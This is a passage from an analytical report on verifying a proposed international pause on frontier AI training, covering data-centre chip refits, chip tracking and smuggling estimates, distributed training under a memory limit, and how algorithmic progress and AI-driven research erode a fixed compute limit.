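The computing capacity of the same 100-megawatt site would then rise from 1.4 × 10^20 to about 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second. However, Epoch AI also reports on its November page that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is slower than 40% a year and amounts to a 2.8-fold increase over four years. Its example fits the slower rate, since Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020.

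Figures for whole data centres support the faster rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. If better chips account for the difference, computation per watt has been rising by about 43% a year. The two records cover slightly different periods and sites, so this is only a rough check.

If both records kept growing at these rates for four years, which is unlikely, the largest site would have about 28 times as much power and 116 times as much computing capacity. A freeze that allowed new chips would slow this growth greatly by preventing the increase in power, but computing capacity would still rise roughly fourfold. To hold computing capacity constant as chips improved by 40% a year, the agreement would have to cut the site's power from 100 megawatts to 26 over the four years.

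### Why agents gain even more

Measuring a refit in FLOP may understate how much it helps AI research. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Some of this growth came from the number of chips sold, so capacity at a site with fixed power would have grown more slowly. But more chips of the same design would have raised both figures equally, so the difference between them, a factor of about 1.8, came from newer chips that can run more agents for the same amount of arithmetic.

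An agent produces its output piece by piece, and for each piece the chips have to fetch large parts of the model from memory and pass results to one another. Faster memory and better connections between chips therefore speed up agents even when the arithmetic is no faster. Nvidia projects that, for one particular model, Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as much output per megawatt as a Blackwell system, though actual gains will probably be smaller. A developer that uses agents as researchers could still add many more of them without a new building.

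Buyers have started to compare hardware by how much work it does per unit of power. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Negotiators could use the same measure in an agreement, but they would have to know which chips each site contained.

### What a refit looks like from outside

Replacing Blackwell chips with Rubin chips might not show up in satellite images. The racks are the same size, and if the site draws the same power, it gives off the same heat. Records from the electricity grid would not change either.

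A switch from air-cooled H100s to liquid-cooled chips is more likely to be visible. The operator might add large dry coolers, which are banks of fans that cool water without evaporating it. Because Rubin chips can use water at 45°C, many sites could also turn off or remove their chillers. An analyst could see that the cooling had changed but might assume, often correctly, that the work was ordinary modernisation.

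Removing chillers would also free some electricity for computing. If an agreement capped a site's total power and better cooling cut its peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, the computing equipment could draw 17% more power. Capping the computing equipment's power instead would avoid this, but an inspector would have to read a meter inside the building to check compliance.

While technicians work on a hall, its fans stop and its heat falls. An operator could hide most of this by refitting one hall at a time. The new racks for a 100-megawatt site would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, perhaps fifty lorry-loads, which is less than one lorry a day if deliveries are spread over two months. Someone who already suspected a refit might find these signs useful, but each has an innocent explanation.

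### Huawei's campus and the trouble with megawatts

Two sites with the same power can differ in computing capacity as much as one site before and after a refit. Epoch AI's November comparison put Huawei's Horinger campus at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger had 18% as much power, based on the underlying estimates of 170 megawatts for Horinger and 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a higher estimate of Colossus 2's computing capacity, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger closer to 5%.

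An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed that it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate that it has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, instead of Epoch AI's figure of 81,000. That is an error of about a factor of 2.5, compared with the usual factor of 1.4 for power, so a wrong guess about the chips can cause a larger error than a miscount of the cooling units.

Xataka reports that Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to infer that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Satellite images did not show the chips themselves. If Huawei filled its first 42-megawatt building there with smuggled Nvidia chips like those in Colossus 2, the building's computing capacity would rise from about 19,000 H100-equivalents to 49,000, and the sales records would not show the change.

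Power is a poor guide to computing capacity even within the United States. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's chips, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt, little more than half the figure for Colossus 2, although part of the gap may come from different ways of counting power.

A freeze that allowed refits would at first favour the United States, because American companies can buy the chips that improve fastest. Epoch AI expects a building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 to use Huawei's new Ascend 950, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts. By this measure the new chips would do less computing per megawatt than those already on the campus, though they may do better at inference. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly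 threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028. Chinese negotiators who accepted a freeze on megawatts would probably want limits on refits too.

### Missile launchers and warheads in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with SALT I. Article I of the agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), barred them from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Launchers were practical to limit because satellites could count them. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), each side could still modernise and replace its missiles as long as it did not significantly enlarge the silos.

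The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already developed missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. According to FAS, it had kept the same number of strategic missiles since 1967, with 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. But it was fitting many of them with several warheads. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, projected that this would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100 with no new launchers.

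The Soviet Union later did the same, and both countries' totals kept rising. *SALT Treaties* concludes that this growth seriously undercut the value of the limits on launchers. Putting new chips in an old building is similar to putting a new missile in an old silo, because satellites still count the same number of buildings or silos while the contents become more powerful.

Even so, the freeze did some good. The Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, and the briefing notes describe stopping that momentum as a gain. Freezing data centres would likewise stop the faster part of the growth. START later partly solved the warhead problem by counting each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads, whatever was actually on it. An AI agreement could similarly assume that every megawatt of capacity powered the best chips its owner could obtain. This would remove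 the advantage of a secret refit, but it would also penalise operators that kept older chips and so push them to upgrade.

### Counting chips as well as megawatts

Supporters of a cap can reply that governments should also limit the supply of new chips. An operator cannot refit a building without them, and far fewer places make chips than host data centres. Wenger's proposal already includes accounts of processors and memory.

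Such a cap would have to count computing power, not just chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A limit on the number of chips would have missed the increase of about 21% in computing power per chip.

Operators would still need some deliveries to replace chips that fail. SALT I let each side build new submarine launchers if it gave up an equal number of older ones. Under a similar rule, an operator could receive one H100-equivalent for each one that inspectors saw destroyed. If the old chips were not destroyed, the owner of the refitted site could set up the 71,000 H100s it removed somewhere else.

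Inspectors could also count the racks. A 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips has only about 560, so a small team could visit them all in a day without seeing any code or data. But inspectors could not tell from a count whether Blackwell chips had been replaced with Rubin ones, because both use the same type of rack. Lockwood lists a Rubin rack as 3.3 times as fast as the most recent Blackwell one. The team would therefore also have to open some of the racks and check the chips' serial numbers against a register.

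Visits would need to be frequent, or cameras would have to cover the doors between visits. At two hours a rack, twenty crews could assemble all the site's racks in about seven working days, though pipes, cables and testing would take longer. If inspectors came only every three months, an operator that finished a refit just after they left could complete three training runs the size of Grok 4's before they returned.

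## Chips that are not in declared data centres

The 71,000 H100s removed from the refitted site would still work in an undeclared building, and the declared sites would look the same as before. An agreement therefore has to cover chips outside known data centres, and negotiators need a rough idea of how many missing chips would matter.

The table assumes that the chips are all in one place and achieve 30% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the times would double.

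| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 days | 26 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 5 hours | 3 months |
| 1,000,000 | 30 minutes | 10 days |

A real project would need longer because it would also have to run experiments. Even so, a secret project could plausibly rival the largest known model with somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Searches become unreliable in the same range. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state was actively hiding them.

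More efficient chips make undeclared data centres harder to find, because they need less power for the same computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin chips could provide the same capacity with about 29 megawatts.

### Counting chips from the factory forward

Advanced chips are much harder to make than to hide, so most proposals for tracking them start at the factory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. After ASML, the next places to count output are the chipmaker TSMC and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory.

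An inspector could use ASML's delivery records to work out which factories can make the most advanced chips. TSMC's records would show how many silicon wafers it processed and how many working chips it cut from them. Memory makers' sales records would provide a second count. If a chip design needs eight stacks of memory and its manufacturer bought 800,000 stacks, there should be about 100,000 finished chips. Server makers' invoices would show who the first buyers were. To hide a large batch, a manufacturer would need its suppliers and customers to falsify their records too.

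This works well for chips made after an agreement starts, but less well for chips sold earlier, because an old invoice names the first buyer and not whoever has the chip now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To show that nobody had hidden 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of the total.

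If production continued, chips sold before an agreement would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. That capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the older chips would account for under two-fifths of the total a year after the agreement. If a pause also stopped production, they would remain almost the entire stock, so the strictest agreement would depend most on finding them.

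Governments would also have to decide what counts as an AI chip. According to the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. The cards are meant for gaming and design and fall just below the limits in American export rules, so a chip register that used the same limits would not have included them.

### China's own production

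Western companies' records cover only part of China's supply of AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025 that American and Chinese AI chips now come from separate production systems. American companies design their chips in the United States and have them made largely in Taiwan, while Chinese companies design and make theirs in China. The separation is not complete. McGuire said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had still found ways to use TSMC and Samsung, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

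China's output of AI chips is small by world standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4% for 2026, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips.

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip this year, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. That is far too few to meet Chinese demand, but even a small share of them could matter to an inspector. If each chip has about half the performance of an H100, a tenth of the year's output would equal almost 40,000 H100s.

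Memory supplies still provide an outside check on Huawei's chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. South Korean sales records could therefore help inspectors estimate how many chips Huawei can finish. This check will weaken as CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, increases production. Mint reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. Inspectors at the factory would also have to account for the discarded four-fifths, because an error in the reported failure rate would considerably change the number of usable memory stacks.

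The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. An agreement would then need inspectors at CXMT and at SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. Inspectors could watch two companies closely, but Beijing would want similar access to TSMC. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, so it would be difficult to agree on who could invite the inspectors.

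### Smuggled chips

American export controls have already tested how well governments and companies can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power at the time. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

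The researchers estimated the total in two ways. One started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations reported as having left legitimate supply chains. The researchers adjusted this figure for false allegations, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. This assumption is an educated guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

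For the other estimate, the researchers started with the grey market inside China. They multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000 chips. The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both rely heavily on journalists' investigations, and neither includes a count of smuggled chips in Chinese data centres.

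The confidence interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, thirteen times the 100,000 that could match Grok 4 in three months. An agreement could not rely on tracking this imprecise. However, export controls are a hard test of tracking because China had no reason to help enforce them, and selling restricted chips is legal there. A Chinese government that wanted a pause to succeed could order companies to register their chips and punish those that refused. This would greatly help to find chips hidden by companies, but not chips hidden by the government itself.

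Comparing two records of the same equipment can reveal that something is wrong. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia visited its sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left some 50,000 unexplained. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Epoch AI also found that China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. An agreement could give inspectors the right to ask where the equipment ended up, which neither comparison could show.

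Stricter rules also seem to have some effect. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

### Rented chips

Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, none of which would have appeared in a count of computing power in China.

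IFP estimates China's total supply of AI compute by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access to foreign data centres. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports IFP's figure for 2026 as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million from remote access. According to Mint, IFP attributes nearly a quarter of the total to remote access and a fifth to smuggled chips. These shares are consistent with IFP's estimate, in Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying*, that the two channels together roughly doubled the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have had.

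The smuggled fifth of IFP's total is about 900,000 H100-equivalents. This is above Epoch AI's median but well inside its range, and IFP's figure covers a later date. "A fifth" is a rough central guess because the evidence about smuggling is uncertain.

Estimates of how much compute China gets through remote access are also uncertain. In April, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that it was more than a third of China's compute. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the estimate to about a fifth, but it used a new method, so the two figures don't show that Chinese companies were renting less. ChinaTalk also calculates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models, because they tend to be in larger clusters than China's own chips.

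The rented chips are at least in buildings that analysts know about. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could easily count those chips, but finding out who uses them would be harder because a tenant can rent through an intermediary. A register under a pause would therefore need to record the user as well as the owner and the address. The US government began restricting this kind of renting in November 2026.

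### Nvidia's location tracking

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign cloud companies specialising in AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that checks which chips a data centre has and where they are. Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, although the new requirement should raise the share.

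Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* describes software that chip owners install on their own servers. It estimates a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel to Nvidia's servers and back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The method may be precise enough to tell Malaysia from Norway, but it cannot identify a building.

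Earlier in November the software was voluntary for most customers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports that Nvidia required it only for cloud companies in South-East Asia seeking to become official partners, and that by default the software did not share chip locations with Nvidia or the US government. The wider requirement is meant to help American export officials audit these companies. Nvidia will continue to inspect chips in person after delivery.

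This kind of tracking is most useful against resale. If a cloud company had registered 10,000 chips and 3,000 stopped reporting, an inspector would know which company to visit and which serial numbers to look for. Tracking would be much less useful against a government that had bought its chips before the software existed. Nvidia planned to introduce location checks on its Blackwell chips first, because older generations have weaker security features.

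China would also have to trust the software. Its cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether the company's products contain backdoors, and Nvidia says they do not. Beijing would probably not let an American company keep the official record of where China's chips are, so a treaty would need a system whose code both governments could examine.

### Training on small groups of chips

A state that expected satellites to find a large hidden site might spread its chips over many small sites. These sites would then have to train one model together, which is slow over ordinary networks.

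In normal training, chips work on different examples, calculate how the model's numbers should change, and combine their results before starting the next round. For a model with 100 billion numbers, stored in two bytes each, each group of chips would have to send 200 gigabytes per round. The draft treaty treats groups of chips as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending the data would take 64 seconds per round, or 74 days over 100,000 rounds. At 1 gigabit per second, the same run would need about five years for sending data.

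Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. Each group can train on its own for many rounds before it shares anything, and it can compress what it sends. But the groups' versions of the model drift apart, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

These methods have produced working models. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used groups of chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). By March 2026 another network of computers had trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and 5 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B.

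Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so distributed training is still far from the frontier. But Covenant-72B reached almost half the draft treaty's limit. A treaty with a limit that low would have to deal with distributed training from the start, while for one that banned only runs larger than Grok 4's, rules on distributed training could probably be added later.

### What a memory limit would change

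The draft treaty bans training a model across several groups of chips that are each below its registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but each group might look legal if inspectors found it alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examined this weakness in the treaty, which other MIRI researchers had written.

A simulator built for the study estimates how well a model would turn out if many small groups of chips, or nodes, trained it over the internet. It extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks. Its results led MIRI to add a memory limit, under which a node with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, would also need registration. Some chips have much more memory for their speed than an H100, so nodes built from them could have more memory under the old rule.

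In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the violator to use five times as many nodes. A government might well pay twice as much for a decisive advantage. The number of nodes is probably the greater obstacle, because the violator would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of them. But nobody has trained a model on a network of this size, and the number needed could fall with better methods or rise with unexpected problems.

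### Whether anyone would find the network

The author thinks it highly unlikely that a violator could keep such a network secret. The argument relies on an initial count of existing chips, on whistleblowers and on challenge inspections.

Governments would start by finding and registering a very large share of existing chips, which is plausible if both governments cooperate and would leave few chips for a secret network. However, a network of 20,000 nodes, each limited to 16 H100-equivalents, would need at most 320,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median estimate for chips already smuggled into China is twice that. If the initial count missed as many chips as today's tracking does, a violator would have enough to build the network.

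With so many nodes, the author argues, no violator could be sure that every technician would stay silent. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each of N people has an independent chance p of reporting the project in a given year, then:

**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If 5,000 technicians each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the chips, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If each has a one-in-100,000 chance, it is about 5%. The chances are not really independent, because technicians who work for the same government face the same threats and hear the same appeals to patriotism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but finds their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A technician who services one small group of chips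 may also have no reason to suspect anything illegal.

Inspectors would need a lead, such as a whistleblower's report, because the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year are far too few to search at random. Even with a lead, the host government could veto the visit. If inspectors found one node, its network traffic might help them find others, although a violator could make the connections harder to follow.

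These obstacles would be most severe for a company or a criminal group, which would have to hide its spending and staff from its own government. A government that broke the treaty would control the police and could give the work to its armed forces. It might also prefer a single secret site. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need far fewer technicians than a network of 20,000 nodes and would avoid the problems of slow connections. Satellites would be more likely to find it, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of that size.

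Small groups of chips could also be useful without training a model together. A group with 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with about a trillion parameters, at one byte each, and have some memory left to run it. Each group could run its own copy, and the groups would hardly need to communicate. A state could use them to run AI agents that search for better training methods, and the memory limit would not prevent this.

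## How algorithmic progress erodes a limit on compute

A limit on compute weakens as methods improve, even if nobody hides any chips. The draft treaty would allow the same 10^24 FLOP in its fourth year as in its first, but by then researchers might know how to train a much more capable model with that much compute.

### What researchers change

The term "algorithmic progress" loosely covers several kinds of work. Researchers design new architectures, which determine how a model computes its output from its input. They filter training data or have other models write it. They tune the training recipe, such as how much to adjust the model after each batch of examples. They also invent new kinds of post-training and ways for a finished model to compute for longer before it answers (inference scaling).

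Some of these changes are tiny. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between the size of the model and the amount of text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the rule made models much too large, and proposed a new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both rules. With 10^22 FLOP, the older rule recommends about 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 40 billion tokens of text, while the newer one recommends about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. The newer rule can match the older rule's result with less than a third of the compute. A developer who switches rules but keeps the same compute budget uses the same chips, building and electricity, and a researcher could explain the change in one conversation.

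A limit on training compute does not count inference scaling, which is the use of more computation when a model answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A model performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^16 FLOP to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A hundred million such answers would take as much computation as the largest training run the treaty allows.

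### How fast methods improve

Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

**compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same performance**

Researchers can measure the effect of a new algorithmic method by training a small model with and without it. Analysts usually estimate progress across the industry by comparing published models of different ages. This is less reliable, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon score near the maximum on the benchmarks.

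Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models were also improving by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. The yearly gain from better methods is therefore:

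**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

The answer depends heavily on the 0.168, which differs between the three families, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) estimates algorithmic progress at about 10-fold a year once post-training is included. Ho gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 and admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. Their agreement is partly a coincidence, because one of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

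The lowest and highest rates measure different things. The lowest comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which studies a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. With the model's size and the data held constant, the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. Followers can copy the leader's methods, so they should improve faster than the frontier.

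### What a fixed limit would allow

If methods improve by a factor g each year, the effective compute of the largest legal training run after t years is:

**10^24 FLOP × g^t**

The last column of the table shows when this would reach 5 × 10^26, the compute that went into Grok 4.

| Yearly gain g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 13 years |
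| 3 (the draft treaty's assumption) | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^28 | 2.7 years |
| 60 (MIRI) | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 1.5 years |

The MIRI row is not a plausible forecast for four years, because followers run out of things to copy once they catch up. But even within the range from 1.6 to 10, a limit would last a decade at the low end and less than three years at the high end.

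A freeze on construction is weaker still, because operators could also replace their chips. With computation per watt rising by 40% a year, a site with fixed power would gain effective compute as follows:

| Yearly gain g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.2-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 18-fold | 310-fold |
| 10 | 14-fold | 196-fold | 38,000-fold |

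The freeze would still hold growth in the largest site's computing capacity to about 3.8-fold over four years, instead of 116-fold. That would cut effective compute by a factor of 30, whatever the value of g. But this calculation assumes that methods would improve just as fast if developers had less compute, which may be wrong.

### Whether better methods need more compute

An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

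The researchers began with small Transformers, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, but making the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

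The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. In both, the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of compute:

**avoidable error = A × compute^(−α)**

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The Transformer's larger exponent means that its advantage grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The fitted curves imply that the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer without most of the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements hardly changed the slope.

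Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. The corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply, the Transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of the total. Both are worth more at larger scales, so a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from the decade's progress.

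If this is right, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers would miss the extra gains that existing methods give at larger scales. They would also find it harder to recognise new methods that work best at large scales, since a small test might show little benefit. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulating compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this could mean for a treaty. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, it estimates that efficiency doubled every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up, but would have doubled only every 13 months for a developer limited to 10^18 FLOP. Over four years, those rates give gains of about 116-fold and 13-fold. Even the slower gain comes mostly from the switch to the Transformer, which can't happen again. Forethought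 concludes that a firm limit on training would work better than its supporters had assumed, and that this weakens the case for banning research.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers tested LSTMs only up to about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another way of running the same check gives a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The total is therefore little more than a guess, although the Transformer and the corrected rule account for most of the progress in every version.

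The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Ho points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores well above it on the scale Ho and colleagues built. A limit on training compute would not have prevented that improvement.

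Post-training may also depend on scale, however. In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. It also cites evidence that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, gain more at larger scales than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Both points suggest that their study may understate how strongly algorithmic progress depends on scale.

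The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times the amount of compute for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain, so developers would keep all the benefits of scale that the study describes and lose only those that appear above the limit. They would lose even less under a freeze on construction, because the largest existing sites could already train models far bigger than any on public record.

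### When AI systems do the research

The historical rates come from years when people did the research. AI agents now do a growing share of it, and they might find improvements that people would have missed or found much later.

Claude's 52-fold improvement in Anthropic's exercise with training code is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved and does not represent a real speedup in training. The exercise also rewards speed, and faster code does not always use fewer FLOP. Code that only kept chips busier would not help a developer under a limit on total FLOP, though it would help one under a construction freeze.

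In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

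Anthropic also tested how well its models choose what to try next. It selected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, 64% of the time. These figures do not show that the models have better judgement than people, because Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement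 between models still matters for a pause, since an agent that chose better experiments would get more out of the same compute.

Better methods could then produce better AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Whether this loop speeds up depends on a number that economists of AI call the returns to research, r:

**doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r**

If r is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho argues that many of them are too low because they assume efficiency has grown only 3-fold a year. But they also attribute to researchers' work some gains that came from larger training runs, which biases them upwards.

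Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards the view that limited compute would slow the loop. Still, Ho gives a probability of about 15% to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year once AI does the research. In that case, a training limit of 10^24 FLOP would, a year later, allow models that would previously have needed 10^29 FLOP, and no treaty body would have time to respond. A separate Epoch AI report from July 2026 suggests that the need for coordination would also slow progress, since millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

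### How much compute the experiments need

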